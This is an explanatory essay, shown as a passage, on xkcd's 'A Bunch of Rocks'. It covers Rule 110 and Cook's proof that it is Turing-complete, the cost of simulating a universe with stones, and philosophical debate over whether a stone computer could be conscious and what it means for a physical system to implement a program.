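# xkcd's "A Bunch of Rocks": a universe computed by moving stones

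## What happens in the comic, and how can rows of stones compute?

*A Bunch of Rocks*, published on 17 November 2008, is number 505 of xkcd, Randall Munroe's webcomic largely about science, mathematics and computing. In it, a man alone in an endless desert builds a computer out of stones and uses it to simulate a universe. Writers on the mind have since used the scene to ask whether stones could be conscious if a computer could.

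### The story

The man, a stick figure readers call Cueball, woke up in the desert one day and does not know why. He never feels hungry or thirsty, and as best he can tell, the sand and rocks go on forever. With an eternity to fill, he rederives modern mathematics in the sand and goes beyond it. He also rederives physics and resolves the remaining problems in quantum mechanics and relativity.

Then he starts laying down rows of rocks. Each row follows from the one before by a simple pattern. With the right rules and enough space, the rows form a computer, and each new row is the next step of the calculation. He programs it to simulate physics, using strings of bits written in stones to describe a particle. The two strings in the drawing both read 00101010, which is 42 in binary. After simulating two particles interacting, he decides to simulate a universe, since he has infinite time and space.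 Eons pass as he walks down a single row. After a great many rows, the simulated particles have moved slightly and one more instant has passed in their universe.

The simulated universe turns out to be the reader's. The man apologizes if you ever see a mote of dust vanish in a little flash, because he must have misplaced a rock at some point in the last "billions and billions of millennia". In the final panel, a student sits through a morning lecture, head in hands, while the man starts to remark on how long the minutes must feel "for YOU". The explain xkcd page *A Bunch of Rocks*, part of a wiki where readers annotate the comics, also includes an alternative interpretation, in which the desert is the daydream of somebody bored in a mathematics lecture.

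The most philosophically important line comes in the middle of the story, when the man grants that he has rocks instead of electricity, "but it's the same* thing", only slower. The asterisk leads to a one-word footnote, "Turing-complete". A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. So "the same" here means only that the stones can perform the same calculations. Nobody in the comic mentions consciousness, and the closest Munroe comes to it is a bored student. Concluding that the student is conscious requires a further premise, usually computationalism, which here means the view that running the right program is enough for conscious experience. Computationalism implies substrate independence, the view that a mind can exist in different materials provided they carry out the right processes.

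Munroe apparently returned to the point in *xkcd: volume 0*, a 2009 selection of the comics with notes in the margins. According to explain xkcd, he adds in the book that things simulated with desert stones are just as real as things simulated with the silicon in your computer. The comparison leaves open how real either kind is, so even someone who thinks nothing simulated is real could accept it.

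### A rule for laying stones

What the man lays out is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, all updated step by step by one fixed local rule. His grid is a single row, and each place in it either has a stone (1) or is bare sand (0). To decide what goes in a place of the next row, he looks at the three places above it: the one directly above and its neighbours to the left and right. Three places can hold eight combinations, so a complete rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 such lists. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. Rule 110 is this one:

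| Three places above | New place |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

The right-hand column, read downwards, is 01101110, the binary form of 110. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Matthew Cook, 2009) gives a version of the rule that is easier to remember. A 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s, and everything else stays the same.

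Starting from one stone on bare sand, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

In the second row, the original stone stays, and a stone appears in the empty place to its left because that place had a stone on its right. The third row grows in the same way. In the fourth, the middle stone of 111 disappears because it had a stone on either side. The gap fills in the fifth row because there is a stone to its right, and in the sixth the three inner stones of 11111 all disappear. The pattern grows one place to the left with every row and never spreads to the right.

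Calling a stone 1 and bare sand 0 is a harmless choice here. It is a simple mapping, a scheme that matches physical states to states of a program. A physical system implements a program when it really runs that program, and philosophers disagree about how much more than a mapping this requires. One candidate is the right counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the system would have done had its inputs or earlier states been different. The man in the desert meets this condition, since he would lay a different next row if he were given 11011 instead of 11111. He is following the rule, not copying a picture.

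The contributors to explain xkcd think Munroe drew Rule 110, and they point to the background of small triangles, but they cite no confirmation from him. Not all readers have agreed. Zack (2008), *Wolfram's Rule 34 in xkcd*, asked about the comic on the programmers' site Stack Overflow two days after it appeared, and one reply identified the pattern of rocks as Rule 126. The question concerned the comic's hidden caption, which mentions Rule 34 as a pun on an internet adage about pornography. Wolfram's Rule 34 would be no use to the man, because under it a lone stone just moves one place to the left in each row, forever. The story needs a Turing-complete rule, and among the 256, mathematicians have a direct proof only for Rule 110 and its mirror images and colour-swaps.

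### From a row of stones to a computer

Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was Turing-complete. According to the notes at Wolfram Science, Wolfram decided to settle the matter in 1991, while starting on the book *A New Kind of Science*, and assigned it to a young assistant, Cook. Cook had the main elements of a proof by 1994, according to MathWorld. *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, which Cook published in 2004, gave the full proof.

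Cook could prove that Rule 110 is Turing-complete by showing that it can imitate another system already known to be Turing-complete. The standard one is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, in which a head moves along an endless tape and reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table. Imitating a Turing machine directly with Rule 110 is hard, so Cook went through intermediate steps and invented a simpler system, the cyclic tag system, for the last one.

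A cyclic tag system has a main string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings, which it goes through one per step, returning to the top after the last. At each step it deletes the first letter of the main string. If that letter was a Y, it adds the current item from the list to the end; if it was an N, it adds nothing. If the list is "YN, N" and the main string starts as Y, the first step deletes the Y and adds YN, leaving YN. The second step deletes the Y and adds N, leaving NN. The next two steps delete the Ns, leaving the string empty. Even a system this simple can do whatever a Turing machine does, given a suitable (and very long) list.

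The last step is to make the stones delete and add letters. If Rule 110 runs for long enough from a random start, most of the row settles into a regular background, which Wolfram Science describes as blocks of 14 cells that repeat every 7 steps. Small disturbances can live in this background and keep their shape. Some stay in place and others drift. Cook's proof uses one kind that moves two places to the right every three rows and another that moves eight places to the left every thirty. People in the field call them gliders. As a glider drifts, the man lays the same arrangement slightly further along in later rows, without moving any stones he has already laid. When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other, destroy each other, or turn into something else, depending on exactly how they were spaced.

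Cook used these collisions to compute. A group of stationary patterns in the middle of the row stores the string of Ys and Ns. An endless stream of gliders moves in from the right, spelling out the list over and over with a marker in front of each item. When a marker hits the first letter of the string, it destroys the letter. If the letter was an N, the marker becomes a barrier that stops the item behind it, but if it was a Y, the marker becomes a pattern that lets the item through. The item then crosses the stored string to the far end, where gliders arriving at regular intervals from the left, which Cook calls "ossifiers", turn it into new stationary letters.

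All this works only if the spacing is right. Cook's 2009 paper gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row, and much of it concerns distances. The ossifiers have to be far enough apart that they don't hit stored letters by mistake, and the lengths of the items on the list generally have to be multiples of six, or the collisions come out wrong. The recipe also lets the man tell when the program has finished, because the sequence 01101001101000 appears in some row if and only if the Turing machine halts.

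The starting row has to continue forever in both directions with repeating patterns, because the list keeps coming in from the right and the ossifiers from the left. According to Esolang's wiki page *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is Turing-complete when it begins from a finite arrangement on bare sand. An infinite desert has room for an infinite row, and the man doesn't have to lay all of it. A stone can affect only the places directly below it and one to either side, so he can work on a finite stretch in the middle and widen it as he goes, filling in the known repeating patterns at the edges. This is roughly how the tiny Turing machines that Cook describes imitate Rule 110, sweeping back and forth over an ever wider piece of tape.

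*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Cook's proof specified the encoder, which turns a program into a starting row, but not how to read the answer back out. The paper adds that part by specifying which cells to read, after how long a delay, and with what sideways shift. A row of stones therefore carries out a particular Turing machine's program only under a fairly elaborate mapping, but one can write the mapping down in advance, and it stays the same from row to row.

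Researchers at first assumed that Rule 110 would need exponentially longer than the machine it simulates. The tag system in Cook's chain cannot detect which letters on its string are next to each other, so it has to store numbers as tallies, with a thousand marks for a thousand, and the strings become enormous. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way around this and reduced the time to a polynomial, a fixed power of the original running time. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives a total on the order of t⁴ log² t steps for small sweeping machines of the kind just described to run a program of t steps. For a program of a thousand steps, this is around 10¹⁴. At one stone a second, the man would need about three million years, ignoring constant factors, which are not small. Exponential time would have meant something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits.

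### What a universe adds

So the footnote is right, at least if the man chose a rule like 110, because the stones can then compute anything a laptop can. But they can simulate a universe only if it is the sort of thing a computer can simulate.

In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a computer with complete knowledge of the initial state could simulate the final theory of physics, at least probabilistically and to any desired accuracy. Aaronson thinks it could, largely because research on black holes and quantum gravity suggests that a region of space holds a limited amount of information. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think it could not, because they believe physics contains something uncomputable that matters for consciousness. If they are right, no arrangement of stones could simulate our universe, however long the man worked.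 Even established physics is difficult to simulate. The Standard Model of particle physics distinguishes left-handed from right-handed particles, and when physicists put theories of this kind on a grid, an unwanted extra symmetry appears. They are still working on ways around it. Munroe covers these difficulties in one panel, in which the man works out the kinks.

The man also needs a starting state for the first row of stones. He could choose a simple one, apply the laws, and get a universe. To get the reader's universe, he would need exactly the right first row, and the comic doesn't show how he found it.

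The simulation also needs memory. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and energy, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity also stores information. He interprets these figures partly as lower bounds on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. Suppose, very generously, that the man needs only one place in the row for each bit. At one place a second, a single row would take him 10⁹⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁸² years, which is some 10⁷² times the universe's present age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. With gravity included, the row would take 3 × 10¹¹² years.

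The real number would be far worse. One reader at explain xkcd complained that Rule 110 is a terrible choice, since it takes dozens of rows and potentially hundreds of cells to run one step of a cyclic tag system, which is itself a painfully roundabout computer. The stones are also a classical computer, and the obvious way for one to describe n quantum bits is to write down 2ⁿ numbers. When n is 10⁹⁰, the length of the row is hardly meaningful. Readers noticed this problem on the day the comic came out. In the comments under *so i decided to simulate a universe* (2008), a post on a quantum computing researcher's blog, one reader was glad that the man has more time than the commenter did to work out quantum particles with classical rocks. Others worried more about fitting relativity onto a grid.

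None of this is a problem for the story, which gives the man infinite time and space. Aaronson observes that a universe running a simulation of ours would presumably have to be bigger than ours, and an infinite desert is. But the last panel understates how long a minute of the morning lecture would take the man to simulate. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe has performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, or roughly 10¹⁰⁴ a minute on average. If the man had to place only one stone for each operation, that minute would take him more than 10⁹⁶ years.

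### The misplaced stone

The comic's apology for the mote of dust contains its only prediction that anyone can check with a pencil. For example, the man could forget the middle stone in the fifth row above, changing 11111 to 11011, and then follow the rule perfectly.

| Correct rows | Rows after the mistake | Places that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 11011 | 1 |
| 110001 | 111111 | 3 |
| 1110011 | 1100001 | 2 |
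| 11010111 | 11100011 | 3 |
| 111111101 | 110100111 | 4 |
| 1100000111 | 1111101101 | 5 |

One wrong position in a row becomes three in the next. The number of wrong positions then falls to two before rising again. A programmer who replied to Zack had built an online toy for switching single cells in such patterns, and called the result a chain reaction.

Under Rule 110, a single missing or extra stone always causes an error in the next row. If the place to its left is bare, that place copies whatever is on its right, so it comes out wrong. If the place to its left holds a stone, the place directly below the mistake comes out wrong instead. But putting a stone in the wrong place, which makes two places wrong, can be harmless. Suppose that in the fourth row, 1101, the man puts the second stone one place too far to the right and gets 1011. The next row is 11111 either way. He couldn't tell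 which mistakes were harmless without going back over the rows.

If a slip survives, what the people in the simulation would see depends on where it lands. In a string that records a particle's position, changing the last digit of 00101010 turns 42 into 43, which might move the particle very slightly, while changing the first digit turns 42 into 170. A slip can also damage the machinery that runs the program, because Cook's construction depends on exact spacing and has no built-in way to repair errors. A stray glider can strike a stored letter or hold up an ossifier, and then the stones are no longer running the physics program. In the toy example above, with the list "YN, N", turning the initial Y into an N empties the string after one step and ends the computation.

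A mote of dust vanishing cleanly is one of the less likely results of an error. A mote a hundredth of a millimetre across contains about 10¹⁴ atoms, and the error would have to delete the records of them all without affecting the surrounding air. Damage spreads slowly, at most one place to either side per row, so in a row of 10⁹⁰ places most of the universe would be safe for a very long time. But the letters of a cyclic tag system pass the reading point repeatedly, and each wrong Y adds a string that should not be there. Unless the man wrote his program to store several copies of everything and correct them, he has no reason to expect the damage to stay that small.

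The time he gives is also too short. If "billions and billions of millennia" means a billion billion millennia, that is 10²¹ years. At one stone per second, he would have covered less than one part in 10⁶¹ of a single row in that time, so he would not yet have computed the reader's next instant.

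## If a computer could be conscious, could the stones be?

So far the stones have only calculated. Whether the student in the last panel actually feels bored is a further question, and the case for saying so goes like this:

1. Running the right program is enough for conscious experience.
2. A Turing-complete system with enough memory and time can run any program.
3. The man's stones are such a system.
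4. So the stones could produce a conscious mind.

Some readers find the conclusion so silly that they take the argument as a refutation of computationalism, its first step. Others are sure enough of computationalism to accept that the stones could be conscious. Neither group pays much attention to the weakest step, which is that the stones can run any program. Turing-completeness guarantees that the stones can compute whatever a given program computes, but not that they do it the way a brain or a laptop does, and having a mind might depend on how the computation is done.

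### An older pile of stones

Philosophers were arguing about stones long before the comic. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined sitting in a locked room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. He knows no Chinese, but the rules are so good that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he would be running one without understanding Chinese.

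Near the end of the paper, Searle adds that the same program can run on many different materials. He cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in a 1976 book how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle calls these "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. He gives no separate argument about stones and expects readers to find the point obvious. But he thinks something other than neurons might produce a mind. Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and he considers this an empirical question, like whether anything other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

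### The desert as a test case

In 2011 a user called dfranke brought the comic into a long argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, against a premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors run any, or we are almost certainly living in one.

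The argument works only if simulated people are conscious, so Bostrom assumes substrate independence. He says it is enough to assume that copying the brain's computational processes in fine detail, for example synapse by synapse, would produce experience. This need not be a necessary truth, and a program that merely behaves like a human need not be conscious.

dfranke (2011), in *We are not living in a simulation*, rejected even this. Suppose a computer simulates two spheres the size of Jupiter orbiting each other. It predicts their gravity perfectly, and nobody standing next to it gets pulled in. Experience is a physical phenomenon too, dfranke argued, so a machine that works out exactly what a person feels need not feel it. To get the experience, you might connect the computer to millions of tiny spark plugs arranged in the shape of a brain, and have it fire them wherever the simulated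 synapses fire. (dfranke suspected that spark plugs were too crude, but they illustrate the idea.)

One commenter replied that a computer that works out 1234 times 5678 really does multiply. So the dispute is about whether experience is more like gravity or more like multiplication, and the commenter doubted that anyone could settle it without an account of how brains produce experience. Another noticed a problem with the spark plugs, which send nothing back to the computer. If someone pulled out the cable, the simulated person would go on describing their feelings in the same words. dfranke answered that a simulator can predict what a spark would do without needing the spark. That is true, but it means that whatever the plugs feel has no influence on what the person says. This is hard to reconcile with dfranke's insistence that experiences affect behaviour, as when someone goes indoors because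 they feel hot.

Later, dfranke asked a commenter to replace the man in the desert with a crude robot that moves the rocks in the same pattern, and to say whether anything in that system could plausibly have human-like consciousness. This change removes the only mind that was certainly there. The commenter wouldn't guess, saying that the important point was that biological material isn't magic, and that exactly which computers would be conscious was an open question. dfranke replied that the desert is conscious under Bostrom's definition, as are certain giant look-up tables, which store a ready-made answer to every possible input.

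dfranke seems wrong about the look-up tables, because Bostrom requires a detailed copy of the brain's processes and a look-up table skips them. The desert example supports dfranke better, since the man could simulate a brain synapse by synapse.

Another participant objected that substrate independence means only that more than one material can run a program, not that any material can. That is correct, but it doesn't exclude stones, which can run one. The same participant granted that if consciousness requires a more specific material than an ordinary program does, computationalism is strictly speaking false, though artificial minds might still be possible. So anyone who thinks a silicon computer could be conscious but the stones couldn't must either give up computationalism or explain why the stones aren't really running the program.

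### Three ways to be consistent

Before asking about the robot, dfranke posted *Eight questions for computationalists* and found three consistent positions in the answers. One is that there are no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red. The stones would then have everything a brain has except speed.

Another answer is that computation is just physics, with every tiny physical change counting as a step. dfranke did not object to this, because it undermines substrate independence. On this view, changing the material changes the computation, so stones could never run what a brain runs.

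The remaining position is that the stones would produce real experience because the laws of nature themselves pick out computations, whatever they run on. dfranke thought this consistent but wildly improbable. The laws would have to treat an AND gate (a basic component that gives a 1 only if both its inputs are 1) made of transistors as equivalent to one made of neurons or desert rocks, and as different from an OR gate (which gives a 1 if either input is 1) made of any of these materials. dfranke argued that this definition would be enormous if written in terms of particles and forces. On a standard way of weighing hypotheses by simplicity, each extra bit of description halves the starting probability, so this hypothesis would have almost none.

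An AND gate can be defined briefly as three parts, each with two possible states, where the third ends up in state 1 only when the other two are in state 1. This definition covers both transistors and rocks, but someone still has to say which physical state counts as 1. Swapping the labels throughout turns the same device into an OR gate, so dfranke is right that physics alone doesn't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate.

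A computationalist could reply that the pattern of changes is what matters, and that swapping the labels doesn't alter it. If experience is nothing more than such a pattern, the laws of nature don't have to mention AND gates, just as they don't have to mention wings. dfranke's objection works best against people who think experience is something extra that computation brings about. Those who think experience is just the pattern still have to explain which patterns a physical object really has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, with enough freedom in labelling, an ordinary object has them all.

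### The man does everything

In a thread on The Philosophy Forum, a poster called "god must be atheist" complained that the comic's stones have no program and that every change comes from the man's thinking. The same poster would accept a brain made of pipes and water, or a machine that moved stones by itself, with switches that responded to data. dfranke's robot is more or less that machine, so the objection applies to the comic's setup and not to stones in general. Another poster wondered whether the man was acting as the computer's processor. He is, and the stones are its memory, which doesn't calculate anything in a laptop either.

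The candidate for consciousness is the whole arrangement of the man, the rule and the rows of stones, so nobody has to claim that the stones are conscious by themselves. Defenders of AI made the same argument about Searle's Chinese room, and he called it the systems reply. He found it hard to believe that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, form a system that does. He answered by imagining that the person memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The person then contains the whole system, Searle argued, and still doesn't understand Chinese.

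But it doesn't follow that nothing going on inside him understands it. The man in the comic wrote the program, so unlike the man in Searle's room, he may know exactly what the symbols stand for, and he could work out from the rows that the student is bored. He still wouldn't feel the student's boredom. If there is any, it belongs to someone else, and the man can't find out whether that someone exists by examining his own mind.

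Searle also complained that the systems reply gives no reason to think the system understands anything. He was right, because the reply blocks his argument without offering evidence for a mind in the room. He added that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so people who attribute understanding to systems that process information will have trouble denying it to stomachs.

### The wait

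Bostrom cites an estimate that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the man needed only one stone for each operation and laid one a second, simulating a single second of thought would take him between 300 million and 3 billion years, even if he simulated only the brain and not the universe around it.

A commenter on dfranke's first post gave the usual reply to worries about speed, using an imaginary chip that simulates Venus. If engineers replace the chip with a faster one, observers inside the simulation can't tell, because they can't count the processor cycles behind each moment. In the same way, the student's clock and thoughts would slow down together. This doesn't settle whether the student feels anything, but if the student does, the lecture doesn't feel 10⁹⁶ years long.

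Simultaneity is a harder problem. One person who answered dfranke's eight questions held that consciousness is essentially embedded in time, because people think while their senses are still delivering new data. The simulation keeps the student's thoughts and senses in step, but only in simulated time. The man lays one stone at a time, and by the earlier estimate a single row takes him 3 × 10⁸² years, so he may lay the stones for two simultaneous neuron firings eons apart. A laptop with one processor also updates its simulated neurons one after another, but with much shorter gaps.

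### Conscious rocks

On The Philosophy Forum, a poster called RogueAI thought that the idea of conscious rocks reduced materialism to "complete absurdity". RogueAI argued that rocks are nothing like neurons, and asked how many rocks consciousness would take and whether a rockslide could have a moment of experience by accident. Kenosha Kid, a functionalist (someone who thinks that what makes a state mental is what it does), said that a system built out of rocks would "by definition" be conscious if it functioned as a conscious brain does. Whether anyone could build one was, for Kenosha Kid, a technological problem.

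The argument depends on the words "by definition," but RogueAI wasn't asking about a definition. A third poster, bert1, pointed out that a functionalist who defines consciousness as a kind of functioning hasn't explained why the functioning should feel like anything.

RogueAI's sense of absurdity is not much better as evidence. When people picture the comic, they picture a man and a few dozen rocks, and they are right that nothing in that picture is thinking. But nobody can picture 10¹⁶ stones for each second of thought, or the patterns they would form over a billion years. The same intuition would count against brains. Another commenter under dfranke's post made this point by replacing "computer" with "brain" in the argument: a brain is only chemicals and electrical impulses, so it is foolish to think it could experience anything. We know this version is wrong from being conscious ourselves,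 not from looking at neurons.

RogueAI also objected that nobody could ever test the rocks for consciousness. Kenosha Kid replied that the problem already exists for animals and other people. The problem is worse for the stones, though. Searle noted that people judge apes and dogs to be conscious because their behaviour makes sense and their bodies are made of material similar to ours. The stones have no such body, and only someone who can decode the rows can see the student's behaviour.

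### Same answers, different machinery

In the LessWrong discussion, dfranke argued that you can write "sort" on any Turing-complete system, but not necessarily "quicksort". This bears directly on the comic's footnote. Sorting is a function that takes a list and returns it in order. Quicksort is one way to do this. It picks an item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats with each group. Any Turing-complete system can imitate quicksort and get the same result, but the imitation may need so many extra steps and translations that people can reasonably disagree about whether the system is doing quicksort or only calculating what quicksort would do.

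In one of eight questions, dfranke asked whether functions or algorithms matter for consciousness. Several people chose algorithms, and one of them said a giant look-up table wouldn't be conscious, though the process that produced it could be. Another thought that a table covering everything a human mind might do in a lifetime would contain consciousness, but noted that it would be larger than the visible universe.

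Unlike a look-up table, the stones go through the intermediate steps, but very indirectly. In a brain, a neuron acts on the neurons it connects to. If the man uses Cook's construction, a neuron's record is a stretch of letters on a long string, and it can affect its neighbour's record only through a long series of collisions between gliders. The causal organisation, meaning which parts affect which others and how, looks nothing like a brain's.

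A computationalist can therefore accept the footnote and still deny that the desert contains a mind, by requiring a machine to reproduce the brain's causal organisation as well as its results. Bostrom leans this way when he writes of structural copying at the level of synapses. But ordinary computers may fail the same test. A processor fetches the numbers for one simulated neuron from memory, updates them, writes them back and moves on to the next, and no wire runs from one simulated neuron to another. Anyone who thinks a laptop could be conscious but the stones could not needs a relevant difference between them, and speed doesn't seem to be one.

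### What else might matter

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, would deny that either the computer or the stones could be conscious. Neurons signal to each other with electrical spikes, but brains also have slower oscillations that spread over larger regions. Drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies, Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends on both. The oscillations make a neuron more or less likely to fire, and a neuron that fires slightly later may take part in the activity of a different group. A computer can store numbers that describe an oscillation and update them very quickly, and a row of stones can encode a voltage, but in his view these only represent the process. A conscious system would need a version of the process itself, with the right physical relations between its parts.

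David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replied that the parts of a computer affect one another, so a simulation has real dynamics and can reproduce the brain's at some level of abstraction. Exact timing can't be essential, because brains are noisy and any neuron could have fired a femtosecond later. Chalmers thinks the real disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters. His reply seems to extend to the stones in the desert. Each stone affects the next row because the man looks at it, and over enough rows the number that stands for a voltage rises and falls.

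Chalmers also argues that low-level details don't matter by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person goes on behaving normally and never reports that their experience is fading, so it would be strange if it were. Godfrey-Smith answers that real replacements would change the timing, and therefore the behaviour, from the start. Chalmers replies that roughly human behaviour is enough, and suspects that surgeons may do this in the coming decades, which would provide evidence. That evidence would be hard to interpret, since parts that preserve behaviour would also preserve the person's reports that nothing is fading. The stones couldn't be tested this way, because a replacement neuron has to respond within milliseconds. To extend the argument to them, Chalmers would need the extra premise that slowing everything down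 makes no difference to consciousness.

Neither Chalmers nor Godfrey-Smith claims to be certain. Chalmers allows that biological views of consciousness are serious possibilities. Godfrey-Smith, in a rejoinder titled *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), gives a 10% probability to the view that simulation could produce roughly human experience.

Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, think consciousness depends on physical structure, not on being alive. They hold that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain one another beyond what they do separately, and they call this amount Φ (phi). On their view, a program matters only through the physical causes that carry it out. They conclude that a conventional computer could simulate a brain perfectly and still have almost no experience, because its circuits are connected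 so differently.

The stones would score even lower, since they affect each other only through the man. Under the theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious, and here that would be the man. But the theory doesn't exclude stone as a material. Φ could be higher for the same program if each place in the row were a small device that sensed its neighbours and set itself by Rule 110. The theory also has absurd consequences. Aaronson objected that a simple grid of logic gates could have an enormous Φ, and Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious.

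The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Seth told the Berggruen Institute, which awarded the essay a prize, that it makes the case that "it might be life" that gives rise to experience. Nathan Gardels, in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, summarised it more strongly, as the view that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. Someone who agrees with Seth can grant that the stones run the program perfectly and still doubt that they feel anything. If experience depends on an organism keeping itself alive, simulating the organism would not produce experience, because a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. The man would then be the only possible conscious being in the desert, and even his consciousness would be in doubt because he never gets hungry.

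## What makes an arrangement of matter count as running a program?

Nearly everyone in the argument so far agrees that the stones run a program, but they disagree about whether this also creates a mind. Yet a stone counts as a 1 only because the man decided that it does. If such a decision is enough to make the stones run a program, other people could decide that objects nobody has arranged are running one too.

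### A bar of hot iron

At least one critic of computationalism has gone on from the comic's stones to a bar of iron. The atoms in iron act as tiny magnets. Above about 770 °C, the metal's Curie temperature, they stop lining up with one another, and (simplifying the physics a good deal) each one flips between up and down at random. If someone could watch all of them, the argument would go like this:

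1. Choose some atoms to stand for a computer's inputs, some for its memory and some for its outputs. Read up as 1 and down as 0, and compare the readings with a run of a program that would make a computer conscious. They won't match.
2. Other people read the same atoms differently. One reads the first atom backwards, another reads the first and third backwards, and so on through every possible scheme.
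3. With enough schemes, one of them matches. Under that scheme, the bar is running the program.
4. If running the program is enough for consciousness, the bar is conscious. It is conscious for everybody, since whether you have experiences doesn't depend on how someone else reads your atoms.
5. The same goes for every other such program, so the bar contains your mind and everyone else's.

The critic concludes that computation alone wouldn't make a machine conscious, but a machine could still be conscious for another reason. Perhaps fluctuating electric fields produce experience, and a laptop running the right program would happen to have the right fields, while the stones in the desert would lack them even if they ran the same program.

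Step 3 is harder than it looks, because fixed labels for single atoms run out in under a hundred steps. A one-kilogram iron bar contains about 10²⁵ atoms. If each one behaves like a fair coin at every step, the chance that a given atom produces a required sequence of 80 readings is about 1 in 10²⁴, so around ten atoms in the bar will produce it. For a sequence of 100 readings, there is almost certainly no such atom, and reading some atoms backwards only doubles the odds. A second of thought takes far more than a hundred steps, so the observers need schemes that change from moment to moment, or that label whole states of the bar.

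### Putnam's rock

Putnam labelled whole states, so he didn't have to rely on chance. His argument, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), starts from the claim that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it. Suppose a rock passes through states a, b, c and d. If A means "a or c" and B means "b or d", the rock has run the program A, B, A, B. If instead A means a, B means "b or d" and C means c, the same rock has run A, B, C, B. With enough moments to label, the rock can match any run of any program that takes no input.

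Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Putnam had done more than anyone in the 1960s and 1970s to establish the view he was attacking, that minds are programs. Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that Searle made a similar claim, that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar.

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, separates the claim that the world is a computer from the claim that people can describe it as one. Putnam's labels show that people can describe the rock as running A, B, A, B, but this is a problem for computationalism only if the rock really runs that sequence. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) gives the example of a thrown rock, which follows its path whether or not anyone models it, but doesn't compute the path by following it.

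### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996) gives the best-known reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. If a program specifies that A leads to B, then a system running it must go from A to B whenever it is in A, however it got there, so matching the states that happened to occur isn't enough. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this requirement. If a cloud had covered the sun at the wrong moment, the rock might have gone from state a to some state e, for which Putnam has no label.

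Most programs also contain instructions that a given run never uses. If the program specifies that state C leads to state D, something about the rock must ensure that it would have gone from C to D, even if it never entered C. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this requirement with multiplication. An object whose behaviour matches 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion is a multiplier only if it would also reliably give the right answers for other numbers.

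Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responded with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every ordinary object goes through the trace of a program's run on one particular input. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether a trace could be enough for a mind. The same question arises for a copy of a finished computation.

The counterfactual demand seems to dispose of the rock, but Chalmers shows that it takes very little to meet it. Give the rock a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Also give it a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever somebody sets it. (A mark on the rock would do.) Now take a program in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D:

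| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock runs A, B, A, B, and if the dial had been at 2, it would have run C, D, C, D. Although the rock only ticks, it satisfies every instruction in the program, including the ones this run never uses.

Allowing inputs only partly solves the problem. Chalmers considers a device that answers 0 to everything, and a program that checks whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If the device also has a dial and keeps a record of every input so far, it counts as running the prime-checking program. By the same reasoning, any two people who behaved alike and carried a video camera and a dial would have the same mind.

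Chalmers blames the kind of program Putnam chose, whose states are single labels with no parts. A brain's state has billions of parts, and what each one does next depends on the others. So Chalmers requires the program's state to be a list of values, each with its own physical region. The regions must affect one another as the program specifies for every combination of values. Even 100 two-valued parts have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the system must be disposed to enter the correct next state from every one of them, which a ticking clock is not.

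A contrived system can still meet the definition, but only on an absurd scale, because every part would have to carry a record of what all the parts had been doing. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers thinks such a system shouldn't count as running the program but admits that the definition includes it. One suggested fix is to require a single uniform mechanism behind each instruction, but Chalmers leaves the details open.

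### The cost of the labels

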